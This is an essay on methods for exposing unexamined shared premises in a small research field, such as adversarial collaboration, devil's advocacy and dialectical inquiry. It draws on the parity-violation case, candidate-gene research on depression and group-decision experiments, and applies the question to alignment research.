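# Methods for Surfacing Unexamined Shared Premises in a Small Research Field

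## Shared premises and the methods for exposing them

A research field's premises are the claims that must be true, or at least assumed, for its work to make sense. Researchers argue over some premises and write others down as assumptions. Nearly everyone in the field relies on still others that the field has not stated, questioned and tested. These unexamined shared premises are hard to find from inside the field, and psychologists, economists and intelligence analysts have devised methods that might help. Some bring together people who disagree. In others, someone is assigned to disagree, or a team imagines that its plan has failed, reviews past cases or works through a list of prompts. Surfacing a premise means stating it clearly enough that someone could deny it. Finding out whether it is true takes further work.

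Premises also shape what researchers can learn from their data. The philosopher Helen Longino, in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996), argues that data become evidence for a hypothesis only with the help of background assumptions. For instance, the data may be correlations while the hypothesis concerns causes. Logic alone can't establish a cause from a correlation, so researchers must rely on assumptions, and two groups with different assumptions can treat the same data as evidence for different hypotheses. When everyone in a field makes the same assumption, researchers can easily mistake their interpretation of the data for the data itself.

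### Three kinds of premise in one physics paper

Lee and Yang (1956), in *Question of Parity Conservation in Weak Interactions*, addressed a puzzle about two unstable particles, the theta and tau mesons. As far as anyone could measure, the two had the same mass and lifetime, which suggested they were the same particle, but their decays suggested otherwise. The theta decayed into two pi mesons and the tau into three. Parity is a number, +1 or −1, that describes how a quantum state behaves under mirror reflection. A pi meson has odd parity (−1), and parities multiply, so two pi mesons give (−1)² = +1 and three give (−1)³ = −1. (The motion of the pi mesons complicates this calculation, and physicists needed years of measurements to establish the argument.) If a decay leaves parity unchanged, the theta and the tau had opposite parities and could not be the same particle.

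Whether they were the same particle was a contested premise. Physicists discussed it widely, and anyone who built on either answer could expect an objection.

The paper also contains a working assumption that its authors state openly. One step of the argument holds "provided the mass of the neutrino is zero". A reader who doubts this can see which sentence to dispute and which conclusion depends on it.

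The unexamined shared premise was that mirror symmetry held everywhere, including in the weak interactions, the forces behind beta radioactivity and the decay of these mesons. Lee and Yang remarked that physicists usually accepted the conservation of parity without asking where it might fail. For the weak interactions, they wrote, it was "only an extrapolated hypothesis unsupported by experimental evidence". Yang (1957) traced the extrapolation in his Nobel lecture, *The law of parity conservation and other symmetry laws of physics*. Otto Laporte found a rule in atomic spectra in 1924, and in 1927 Eugene Wigner derived it from the mirror symmetry of electromagnetic forces. Physicists then applied the rule to nuclear reactions, beta decay and the new mesons, and took its success as support for mirror symmetry.

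Beta decay was the most thoroughly studied of the weak interactions, but years of data had fitted the premise of mirror symmetry without testing it. If the force has a mirror-symmetric part of strength C and a symmetry-breaking part of strength C′, a difference between left and right shows up only in the product CC′. Lee and Yang worked through the quantities that experimenters had been measuring and found that each depended on |C|² and |C′|² separately, not on CC′.

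Any physicist could have stated parity conservation. But a premise can be familiar and still go unexamined if nobody asks what supports it in the specific case where the work depends on it.

### Four tasks

"Exposing a premise" can mean stating it, finding someone who denies it, testing it, or acting on the result. The parity case shows how separate these tasks can be.

Stating the premise did little by itself. At a meeting of physicists in the spring of 1956, Richard Feynman raised Martin Block's suggestion that the weak interactions might not conserve parity. Yang answered that he and Lee had looked at the idea and it had not led anywhere. Feynman did not push it much further, according to a participant's recollection on Web of Stories, an archive of recorded interviews. In May, the same participant presented the idea to a packed hall in Moscow as one of three hypotheses about the puzzle.

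It is hard to find anyone in these accounts who was convinced the premise was false. Yang said in his lecture that the prospect of a violation "did not appeal to us" and that frustration with every other explanation had driven the two of them to it. *October 1956* (2022), from the American Physical Society (APS), recounts that Wolfgang Pauli, one of the founders of quantum theory, wrote that he did not believe the Lord was "a weak left-hander", and that many others shared his view. The 

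physicists who moved the field from stating the premise to testing it were thus only considering that it might be false. They were prompted by an anomaly, two mesons that matched too well. A field whose premise produces no such anomaly needs another way to start questioning it.

To test parity conservation, Lee and Yang proposed a new kind of experiment that would line up the spins of cobalt nuclei and count the electrons emitted at each angle θ from the spin. The count should follow (1 + α cos θ) sin θ, where α is proportional to the product CC′ that earlier measurements had missed. If more electrons leave on one side than on the other, α is not zero, and the decay differs from its mirror image. Wu, Ambler and colleagues (1957) carried out the experiment in *Experimental Test of Parity Conservation in Beta Decay*. They had to combine beta-decay measurement with very low temperatures, which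 nobody had done before, and they found a very large asymmetry.

Other laboratories soon found violations in additional weak interactions. Physicists then gave up the premise for weak interactions but kept it for strong and electromagnetic ones, where they had good evidence for it.

Fields do not always act so readily once a premise is exposed. Longino makes it a condition of objectivity that a community not only tolerate criticism but change its beliefs over time in response to it. A field may still have good reason to keep a premise it cannot yet test, and it is then sensible to record the premise as a working assumption. The experiment on cobalt nuclei gave an answer within months, but premises about the future, or about what would be good, allow only weaker tests, such as forecasts, comparisons with past cases, and argument.

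### Small fields and alignment research

A field is small, in the sense used here, when few people work in it and they keep meeting one another. They have similar training, apply to the same funders, attend the same meetings and review one another's work. Headcount alone does not make a field small, because a few hundred researchers in unrelated departments with different funders would meet more people who think differently than the same number in one social circle would. Large groups can also leave a premise unexamined, as the crowd in the Moscow hall suggests, but a small field has fewer people who might object to the premise.

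Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals and follow the limits that people intend for them. Much of it looks ahead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, though definitions vary. Two premises often attributed to the field are that AGI is inevitable, meaning someone will build it whatever any group decides, and that it is desirable, usually on condition that it is aligned. Alignment research belongs to the wider field of AI safety, whose boundaries are unclear. On a simple account, a project counts as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that this account is in tension with how safety researchers and organisations think and talk about their field.

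Most of the available descriptions concern AI safety as a whole, and several suggest a small field. The columnist Parmy Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, researchers worried about existential risk from AI have built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia and may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its baggage. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* traces how the community's ideas develop and spread, and names career advising, web forums, AI forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. A newcomer could meet the same outlook in all of these places.

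The evidence on funding is more mixed. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), whose figures are often best guesses, estimates that Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025. The next largest funder on its list directed about $60 million. But *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), a dataset of 323 events in the field's history, shows government money overtaking philanthropy around 2023 and records 24 new organisations in 2024, more than in any other year. The two sources are hard to reconcile because the bulletin covers mainly philanthropies and the genealogy's funding comparison uses only itemised grants. The field probably depends less on a single donor than it once did, though anyone who needs philanthropic money still has to consider Coefficient Giving first.

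### What each method asks for

Adversarial collaboration requires researchers who actually disagree to run a joint study, agreeing in advance on its design and what each result would mean. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, describe it as a way for investigators "with clashing models" to test competing predictions. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted it as a replacement for the usual round of critique, reply and rejoinder. In *Adversarial Collaboration*, he recalls that one of his own collaborations also needed an arbiter whom both sides trusted.

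The ideological Turing test asks someone to state an opposing view so well that people who hold it mistake the writer for one of them. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed it on Econlib (2011), by analogy with Alan Turing's test of whether a computer can pass for a human. Under his proposal, one outsider joins five adherents in a chat room. Readers who share the adherents' view ask questions for an hour, then vote on who the impostor is. This test also needs opponents, because the judges must hold the view being imitated.

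Searching for cruxes is a more loosely related method. A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's mind about the main issue in a dispute. Two people who look for one may find that their disagreement rests on a premise neither had mentioned, but the method requires that they disagree in the first place.

When nobody in a group disagrees, the group can appoint someone to dissent. In devil's advocacy, a person is assigned to argue against the group's view, whether or not they disagree with it. In dialectical inquiry, a second team builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions, and the two sides debate. A group can use either method if it has willing participants, but it cannot produce authentic dissent on demand, because that requires someone who actually holds the opposing view.

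In a premortem, a team assumes that its plan has already failed, and each member writes down why. The psychologist Gary Klein (2007) contrasts this in *Performing a Project Premortem* with an ordinary critique, in which team members consider what might go wrong. Klein wanted to make it safe for knowledgeable people with worries to speak up, so the method depends on somebody on the team having a worry or being able to think of one.

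A forecaster who takes the outside view starts from how similar past cases turned out, then considers the details of the present case. The forecaster has to judge which past cases count as similar, and this set is called the reference class. Colleagues who share a premise may well choose the same one.

The remaining methods work from lists. In a key assumptions check, analysts list what their conclusion depends on and question each item. In strategic assumption surfacing, groups identify the assumptions behind a plan, rate how important and how certain each one is, and argue over the ratings. The Toolbox dialogue method supplies ready-made prompts. Hubbs, O'Rourke and Orzack explain in *Responding to unacknowledged disciplinary differences with the Toolbox dialogue method* that members of a research team score statements such as "Value-neutral scientific research is possible" and then discuss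 their answers. The prompts express commitments that seem obvious in some disciplines and foreign in others, so the method needs a group drawn from different disciplines.

Most of these methods depend on disagreement, so they may not expose a premise that everyone present accepts. Heterodox Academy's *The Adversarial Collaboration Method for Research and Scholarship* (2026), a guide for academics, offers adversarial collaboration as a way to tackle "contested research questions", which somebody must already be contesting. A devil's advocate can only oppose a view that the group knows it holds. Longino hoped that criticism among people with different points of view would stop any assumption from prevailing just because it was common or invisible. McCarthy (2001), in *Claiming to Know*, relays an objection from Jon Levisohn, a fellow philosopher of education, that a background assumption is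 likely to be invisible to anyone who holds it, and the members of a community are likely to hold the same ones, so there may be nobody in the community able to point it out. Longino does require that all relevant perspectives get a hearing, but someone must first recognise which perspectives are relevant. The premortem, the outside view and the written list don't need an opponent, but if insiders imagine the failure, pick the past cases and write the prompts, they may leave out what they all take for granted.

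## Why a small field can miss its own premises

Members of a field can criticise one another's work carefully and still fail to question a premise they share. Longino, in *How Values Can Be Good for Science*, argues that scientists rarely state the background assumptions that connect their data to their hypotheses, and that these assumptions become visible only through criticism from other points of view.

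In Longino's account, criticism works only in a community that meets four conditions. The community needs recognised venues for criticism. Its members must change their beliefs in response to the criticism they hear. Its standards must be public, so that a critic can appeal to something the others already accept, and the standards themselves must be open to challenge. Intellectual authority must be roughly equal, so that a consensus does not rest on power or on shutting dissenters out. Longino does not mean that everyone's opinion counts the same on every question. In a later version, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002), every perspective starts with some claim to be heard, but people can lose standing if they fail to respond to criticism.

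Even in a community with good procedures for catching errors, criticism works best on assumptions that only some members hold. If everyone holds an assumption, nobody challenges it. Longino adds that coming through those procedures may even strengthen it. Her remedy is criticism from other communities, though she concedes that a community able to supply it may be too distant in space or time. She therefore calls an assumption narrowly justified if it has survived criticism from every perspective inside the community, and broadly justified if it has also survived criticism from outside. A small field can reach narrow justification quite easily because it contains few perspectives.

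A field does not have to give up a premise just because someone has exposed it. Unless the premise conflicts with agreed data or with the community's values, goals or other assumptions, Longino asks members only to acknowledge that it could be otherwise and to "withdraw excessive confidence".

### Alternatives that nobody has thought of

Outside critics are most useful when they can offer a different assumption, but the philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that often nobody has one. He draws on the history of science, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates with theories of motion. Aristotle's, Descartes's and Newton's theories each dominated in turn, and the evidence available in each period also supported the theories that later replaced the dominant one. Scientists did not consider those alternatives because they had not yet conceived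 of them. Stanford infers that today's scientists are probably missing alternatives too. Even if modern theories are far better than Newton's, it is harder to believe that the scientists who hold them are more imaginative than he was.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher had already answered a related worry about rival theories that fit the same data: "give us a rival explanation, and we'll consider whether it is sufficiently serious". *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* objects more specifically that history does not show that plausible unconceived alternatives exist in any particular domain. Both objections fairly limit the argument, because a general record of missed alternatives gives a field reason to look for them but is a poor reason to abandon a given premise before anyone has found an alternative to it.

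Peter Godfrey-Smith raised a different objection, that a community can cover possibilities its individual members miss, provided it is large enough and has the right incentives. Stanford (2015), in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science*, replied that the incentives have become worse. The gentleman amateurs of earlier centuries mostly paid for their own work and could ignore their colleagues' opinions. Professional scientists depend on those opinions for their living, and since the Second World War they have also needed panels of peers to approve their projects in advance. Stanford cites two experiments on reviewers. Mahoney found in 1977 that referees rated a manuscript's methods higher when its theoretical perspective matched their own. Resch and colleagues found in 2000 that reviewers rated invented studies of conventional treatments above those of unorthodox ones, even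 when the evidence was equally strong.

The experiments show that reviewers favour what they already believe, but not that scientists think of fewer alternatives than before. Stanford also admits that it is hard to weigh the changes he describes against others, such as a more diverse membership. But Godfrey-Smith's defence is already weak for a small field, because the community isn't large and its members depend on one another for publication and money.

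### What thirty agreeing experts are worth

A little algebra shows how much a shared error can reduce the value of agreement. Suppose n experts each estimate a quantity whose true value is T. Expert i's estimate is

xᵢ = T + S + eᵢ

where S is an error that all the experts share and eᵢ is that expert's private error. Assume that the errors are independent of one another and average zero, with variance s² for the shared error and p² for each private one. A single expert's error then has variance σ² = s² + p², and the errors of any two experts have correlation r = s²/(s² + p²).

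Averaging the estimates cancels much of the private error but none of the shared error. The average therefore has variance s² + p²/n, which equals σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. An average of m fully independent experts, each as accurate as these, would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

With 30 experts and a correlation of 0.5, m is 30/15.5, or about 1.9, so the 30 experts are equivalent to roughly two independent ones. With 300 experts, m is still only 1.99, because it approaches a limit of 1/r, here 2, as n grows. With a correlation of 0.1, 30 experts would be equivalent to 7.7 independent ones, and the limit would be 10.

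The experts can't detect this by comparing their answers. S moves every estimate by the same amount, so the differences among them reflect only private errors. In the example with 30 experts and r = 0.5, the usual standard error of the average, computed from the spread of the estimates, would be more than five times too small.

One outsider who is as accurate as any of the 30 but does not share S raises their combined worth from about 1.9 to 2.9, a bigger gain than 270 more insiders would bring. The field gets the full gain only if it gives the outsider about a third of the total weight. If it counts the outsider as one voice among 31, the combined worth rises only to about 2.1. This may be why Longino's condition about intellectual authority matters so much in practice, since a field can learn almost nothing from a critic if it lets them speak but gives their view too little weight.

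The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration. Measuring r for a real field would require knowing the true answers to many of its questions, and many premises are not numerical estimates at all. The formula shows that agreement among people with the same training and reading is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent people, but it doesn't show whether a given premise is false.

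More discussion does not reliably help. In hidden-profile experiments, psychologists have found that groups tend to dwell on what all their members already know. Close contact can also make a community settle on an answer too early. The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled scientists as a network in which each shares results with the others they are connected to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the scientists were most likely to agree on the correct hypothesis when they were arranged in a ring, each hearing from two neighbours. When everyone heard from everyone else, they agreed sooner but sometimes settled permanently on the wrong hypothesis. Zollman suggests that something similar happened with stomach ulcers. Researchers gave up the idea that bacteria caused them and blamed acid, until a new staining method revealed *Helicobacter pylori*.

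Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner showed in 2017 that Zollman's result depends heavily on the model's settings. The danger from dense communication almost disappears when there are more scientists or a bigger difference between the hypotheses. This finding is less reassuring for a small field where everyone reads the same web forum and the question is hard than for a large field with clear evidence.

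### Kuhn's case for leaving premises alone

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn gave the best-known defence of shared premises in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He called most research "normal science", meaning steady progress along lines that an accepted theory suggests. Researchers who agree on the basics don't have to argue for them in every paper, so they can take up problems too detailed to interest anyone still debating first principles. Shared premises also make failures easier to notice. The theta and tau mesons puzzled physicists because they expected parity to hold exactly. Without that expectation, they might have seen one particle with two ways of decaying and not noticed a problem.

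Kuhn's defence excuses a good deal of reliance on unexamined premises. A physicist who used parity to analyse atomic spectra in the 1930s had no duty to test it first, and a field that kept reopening all its premises would get little else done. But the defence works best when a premise leads to precise expectations that can fail. It doesn't justify extending a premise to areas where nobody has tested it, as physicists did when they assumed that parity held in beta decay. It is also weaker for premises about the distant future or about what would be good, because researchers can do detailed work for years without finding an anomaly.

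Kuhn relied on young scientists and newcomers to propose alternatives when normal science ran into trouble. In American biomedicine, at least, they have had less freedom to do so. Stanford cites figures from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. The median age at which PhD researchers first led an NIH-funded project rose from 36 in 1980 to 42 in 2002. Researchers under 40 received more than half of the agency's competitive awards in 1980 and fewer than 17% in 2003.

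A field could also divide the work, with most members building on a premise while a few try to do without it. Kitcher argued that such a division can be rational even for scientists who mainly want credit, because an unorthodox approach has few competitors. Michael Strevens thought the reward for being first would already push some people towards new approaches. Muldoon and Weisberg object, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that scientists rarely know enough about what others are doing to make these calculations. Also, nobody will volunteer to work without an unexamined premise until someone has pointed it out.

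### Candidate genes for depression

Researchers have observed fields in which a shared outlook changed or produced unreliable results. In the cases described here, nobody used a deliberate method for surfacing premises. New data, newcomers or independent teams brought about the change or exposed the unreliable results. Deliberate methods have to improve on what happens without them.

From the 1990s, many researchers looking for genetic causes of depression picked genes that seemed biologically relevant, most often the serotonin transporter gene, and tested whether particular variants were more common in people with depression. This method depended on the premise that at least some of these variants had effects large enough to detect in samples of a few hundred people. By 2013, according to *The Genetics of Major Depression*, a literature search returned more than 1,500 articles on genetic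 associations with the disorder, and researchers had tested almost 200 genes. Few groups agreed with one another. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, covered 26 genes and gave a statistically significant result for seven.

The premise survived failed replications because researchers could explain them. An influential study in the early 2000s reported that stressful events were more strongly linked to depression in people with one variant of the serotonin transporter gene. Anyone who found no direct effect could then suppose that the gene mattered only under stress, or that a different variant of the same gene was responsible. A review of 103 studies of such gene-environment interactions, all published between 2000 and 2009, found a median sample of 345 people. Of the new findings, 96% were statistically significant, compared with 27% of the attempts to replicate earlier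 ones.

Meanwhile, other geneticists had begun to scan the whole genome without choosing genes in advance. In a scan of about 480,000 people, the strongest single variant raised the odds of depression by about 4% (an odds ratio of 1.044). A study would need roughly 34,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that size, about a hundred times the median sample in the earlier work.

Richard Border and his colleagues at the University of Colorado Boulder then tested the premise directly. They took the 18 most-studied candidate genes for depression, preregistered their main analysis plan and assembled data on about 620,000 people. Supporters of candidate genes had blamed earlier null results on crude diagnoses and neglect of the environment, so the team tried several definitions of depression and several kinds of adversity, including childhood abuse. They also checked whether errors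 in measuring depression could explain their results. CU Boulder's *Do depression genes exist?* (2019) reports that the 18 genes were no more associated with depression than randomly chosen genes. Border said that the search for a handful of genes that determine depression was "doomed to fail".

The premise had received some scrutiny, since critics had suspected for years that the samples were too small. But they lacked a test large enough to settle the matter until affordable genome-wide measurement and large collections such as UK Biobank, which covers half a million people, made one possible. Candidate-gene researchers could have asked much earlier what size of effect their samples could detect, and a written list of assumptions might have prompted them to.

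Later work has mostly supported Border's team. *Investigating the role of the relaxin-3/RXFP3 system in neuropsychiatric disorders*, a candidate-gene study of a different signalling system in the brain, reports no significant associations and endorses the move to genome-wide scans. But some researchers still use the older approach. In *A Systematic Review of Candidate Genes for Major Depression*, Norkeviciene, Gocentiene and colleagues (2022) reviewed studies published between 2012 and 2019 to select genes associated with the disorder. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, another review, describes signs that single genes alter the link between exercise and depression, but warns that no one common variant is likely to have a large and reliable effect on that link.

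### After a star scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck is the source of the quip that science advances one funeral at a time. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested the idea on the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died prematurely. It compared publication before and after each death with publication in similar subfields whose leaders were still alive. Early deaths suit this test because their timing usually has nothing to do with how well the leader's ideas are doing.

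After a star scientist died, former collaborators published much less in the subfield. Scientists who had never collaborated with the star published more, by 8.6% on average in the working-paper version by Azoulay and colleagues. Many of them had not been active in the subfield before. Their articles drew on different earlier research and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

These newcomers often used ideas from elsewhere to work on the subfield's mainstream questions. So in many cases somebody in a neighbouring area already had the alternatives but had stayed away, which means the alternatives were not unconceived in Stanford's sense. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders seem reluctant to challenge a field's leader while the leader is alive. Even after the leader's death, intellectual and social barriers and a lack of resources could keep outsiders away, and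 they entered only where the remaining scientists were less hostile to "foreign" ideas.

The study measured articles and citations, so it bears only indirectly on premises. A newcomer may bring a new technique but share every assumption of the people already in the field, and a highly cited article can be wrong. The average rise of 8.6% is also modest. Still, the result suggests that a small field with a few dominant figures may have potential critics nearby whom its members never hear from, and that they could invite those critics in while the dominant figures are still alive.

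### Independent teams and repeated findings

A field can also mistake repetition for confirmation. In *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019) examined more than 51,000 published claims that a particular drug raises or lowers the activity of a particular gene. They compared these claims with the results of a separate programme of automated experiments that had measured the effects of many drugs on many genes. They then looked more closely at about 2,500 claims with at least two findings in the literature.

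Some of these claims came from centralised communities, where many papers shared authors and used similar methods. Others came from more independent teams with more varied methods, and these held up better in the automated experiments, as the correlated-error formula predicts. If two papers share an author, a method and a set of assumptions, the second adds less evidence than it appears to.

The comparison does not prove that centralisation caused the weaker results, because communities may differ in other ways, such as the difficulty of the effects they study. Danchev and his colleagues also had the unusual advantage of an outside set of experiments to check thousands of claims against.

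## Experiments on assigned and real dissent

A field can appoint a critic from among its members instead of waiting for newcomers. Management scholars took up this idea in the 1960s because executives also tend to rely on unwritten assumptions when planning strategy. Psychologists came to the subject through an interest in how a dissenting minority affects a majority. Their experiments give fairly good evidence that disagreement helps a group decide, but it is less clear that an appointed critic can substitute for a sincere one.

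### Two ways to appoint an opponent

In devil's advocacy, one person proposes a plan and another acts as a hostile critic. The critic looks for inconsistencies, inaccuracies and irrelevant material, then writes a report or confronts the proposer in front of the decision-makers. The decision-makers then accept the plan, change it or start again. The method requires little more than one willing critic. According to the University of Udine's *Dialectical Approach*, a short guide that follows the management scholars Richard Mason and Ian Mitroff, the method is useful for exposing assumptions but tends to emphasise the negative. A critic can do the job well without offering an alternative.

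In dialectical inquiry, a much more demanding method that Mason described in 1969, one team develops a plan and lists the few assumptions it depends on. A second team replaces each assumption with a plausible counter-assumption, then uses the replacements to look for new data, reinterpret old data and build its own plan. Both teams present their plans to a review group that includes the senior manager. Each team probes the weak points of the other's plan while a facilitator keeps the argument friendly, and the reviewers listen for important assumptions that neither team has mentioned.

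When the arguments become repetitive, the facilitator stops the debate and everyone takes a break to socialise. Then they all work on a single list of assumptions, discarding the unacceptable ones. Where two assumptions compete, they either reword them until both sides can accept them or devise a simple test to decide between them. The agreed list becomes the basis for a new plan.

Suppose depression researchers in the 1990s had tried this. The first team plans to test the serotonin transporter gene in a few hundred people, and its list includes the assumption that some variants have effects large enough to detect in a sample that size. The second team assumes that every variant has a tiny effect, so it plans a study of tens of thousands of people, as geneticists eventually did. The exercise would have worked only if somebody had listed the assumption about effect sizes or a reviewer had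 noticed that it was missing. A devil's advocate could have raised the same issue by asking how small an effect the study could detect, but the role doesn't require that question.

### Judges, predictions and business games

In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared both methods with consensus, in which a group talks until it agrees. Groups analysed a business case, and judges rated the assumptions and plans they produced. Groups using either form of structured conflict made better decisions than consensus groups but were less satisfied with the process.

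Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, explained the advantage by showing that the two conflict methods make better use of members' individual abilities. Groups using them produced recommendations and assumptions of significantly higher quality than the average of their members' individual work. This is a fairly weak test, since a group could pass it and still do worse than its best member.

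Using judges is a sensible way to mark a business case that has no right answer, and it helps that these judges rated assumptions as well as plans. But it would be a poor way to detect a premise that a whole field shares, because a judge from that field would probably hold the premise too and give good marks to any assumption that agreed with it.

Other researchers had people learn to predict a quantity from several clues, each only loosely related to it, and judged decisions by the accuracy of the predictions. The results were equivocal. Schweiger and Finger (1984), in *The comparative effectiveness of dialectical inquiry and Devil's advocacy*, argued that biases in the tasks, possibly including the order of presentation, had affected the comparisons.

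Chanin and Simko (1991), in *The Boundaries Extended*, reran the 1986 design with a computerised business game in place of the written case. They used 16 groups of four undergraduates and eight groups of four managers. The groups using dialectical inquiry budgeted significantly more for factories and for research and development than groups using any other method. Chanin and Simko counted this as better long-term planning, which it may have been, though a company can also invest too much. This time the participants preferred structured conflict to consensus and, according to Chanin and Simko, found dialectical inquiry exhilarating. Only two groups of managers used each method, so the experiment is weak evidence by itself.

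According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that individuals exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than those who were not. *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) reviews 52 studies. The experiments favour devil's advocacy, while the case and field studies support dialectical inquiry. The experiments mostly used students, whereas the field studies used working managers and were the only ones to involve real leadership. Dialectical inquiry may need a senior person who cares about the outcome. Organisations may also be more likely to let someone write up an elaborate exercise when it has gone well.

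A more basic problem with many of these comparisons is that a devil's advocate brings structure to a meeting as well as disagreement, and the structure alone might improve the decision. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) raised this objection in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* and designed an experiment to isolate the effect of disagreement.

### Choosing a pilot

They used a hidden profile, a task in which a group can find the best answer only by pooling what each member alone knows. The facts everyone has favour the wrong option, while the facts that favour the right one are divided among the members, so no member can identify it from their own share. Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the design in 1985. In their study, 83% of groups chose the best option when every member had all the information, but only 18% did when the information was divided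 into a hidden profile.

Schulz-Hardt and his colleagues asked groups of three students to choose a pilot for an airline. Each of the four candidates had ten attributes, such as being able to concentrate for long periods or being known as a know-it-all. Each student saw six of the ten.

| | Complete file | What each student saw |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate C | 7 good, 3 bad | 3 good, 3 bad |
| Candidates A, B and D, each | 4 good, 6 bad | 4 good, 2 bad |

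All three students saw the same four good points about A, but each saw a different two of A's six bad points. For C, they all saw the same bad points, but each saw different good points. In trials of the material, 62 of 71 students who read the complete file chose C, compared with 9 of 83 who read one student's share.

In the main experiment, the students studied their sheets, wrote down which candidate they preferred and handed the sheets back. The experimenters then formed groups according to those preferences. They told each group that its members held some unique information and that one candidate was clearly the best, and required a unanimous decision. They analysed 135 groups.

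| Preferences before the discussion | Groups that chose C |
|---|---|
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, and nobody preferred C | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one preferred C | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Every member had the complete file | 19 of 19 (100%) |

The 12 successful groups in the second row are the most interesting for a field with a shared premise. None of their members initially preferred C, the correct candidate, but disagreeing about the other candidates led all 12 groups to choose it.

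That result is also the least certain, because the difference between 7% and 26% is barely significant (p = 0.044) and would not have been significant if one more of the unanimous groups had chosen C. Earlier experiments were less encouraging. The groups in which Stasser and Titus tried to create disagreement did no better than the rest (12% against 24%), though the attempt seems to have produced the intended disagreement in about a quarter of the groups at most. In a 2002 experiment by Brodbeck and colleagues, groups with a single dissenter found the best option only 5% of the time. There is much stronger evidence that it helps to have someone in the group who already prefers the right answer (p = 0.001).

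Dissent seems to have helped mainly by keeping people talking. Unanimous groups spent about 15 minutes on the decision and mentioned 54% of the available information. Groups that disagreed spent about 26 minutes and mentioned 71%. One unanimous group compared preferences, found they matched, and chose its candidate without mentioning any facts about the candidates. But longer discussion is probably not enough, because in several other hidden-profile studies more intense discussion did not significantly improve decisions. The groups that disagreed also spent less of their time repeating what everybody already knew or what supported their own preferences.

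A field with a false premise may be in a similar position. If a few researchers each have an odd result or a private doubt, an argument could bring these together. But in the pilot experiment the group always held enough information to find the right answer. Researchers in a field can argue indefinitely without finding the evidence against a premise if none of them has it.

### Sincere and appointed critics

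The students who disagreed about the pilot were sincere, even if they had formed their opinions only minutes earlier. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has compared sincere dissenters with appointed ones, or devil's advocates, and describes her first experiment in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). People in groups of four sat behind partitions and exchanged computer messages about an injury compensation case. A sincere dissenter prompted the others to think more widely, whereas a devil's advocate seemed mainly to prompt them to think of further support for the view they already held.

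This is a serious worry when the method is used on a shared premise. Members of a field could listen to the appointed critic, answer the objections and become more confident in the premise, even though nobody, including the critic, had doubted it. Longino had a similar concern about assumptions that pass through a community's usual procedures for criticism.

In the first experiment, the group did not know what the devil's advocate really thought. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) therefore varied what groups knew about the advocate's own view. Some groups knew that the advocate agreed with the assigned position, some knew that the advocate disagreed, and some were told nothing. Judged by the number and quality of the solutions that people came up with, an authentic dissenter did better than the devil's advocate in all three conditions.

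Surprisingly, the advocate did worse even when everyone knew that the advocate believed the argument, so insincerity can't explain the result. Perhaps people feel less need to take an argument seriously once someone has announced it as an exercise, even if the speaker means it.

*Better Than Individuals?* (O'Connor and Nemeth, 2019), a review of research on group creativity, concludes that dissent stimulates wider thinking even when the dissenter is wrong or not valued by the group, but that the dissent should be authentic. Much of the case for authenticity comes from Nemeth and her collaborators. The 2001 experiment counted and graded solutions but did not measure whether groups reached correct decisions.

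*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) examined genuine and contrived dissent as remedies for biased information search, the habit of looking for material that supports what one already prefers. The participants were 201 employees and managers rather than students. The later paper on choosing a pilot cites the study as evidence that a dissenting minority makes the majority more receptive to new information that contradicts its preferences.

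Devil's advocacy has done better in some other experiments. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013) found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions on a hidden profile than groups that discussed it freely. They expected the benefit to shrink when the shared information pointed more strongly to the wrong answer. A premise that a whole field takes for granted is probably such a case. The groups with a devil's advocate also had more personal friction, which Waddell and his colleagues thought might make a decision harder to carry out. De Dreu and Weingart note that the improvement in decisions from disagreement also breaks down quickly as conflict becomes more intense.

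The most useful comparison for a small field may be *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009), which combined the two kinds of dissent. It studied escalation, the tendency to keep putting money into a losing course of action, in groups of three whose members either agreed or disagreed about how to divide money between two alternatives. Some groups also had a devil's advocate. Escalation fell in groups that had both disagreement and a devil's advocate. The role may therefore help people who already disagree make use of their disagreement, but this result gives little reason to expect it to help a field whose members all accept the premise in question.

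### From options to premises

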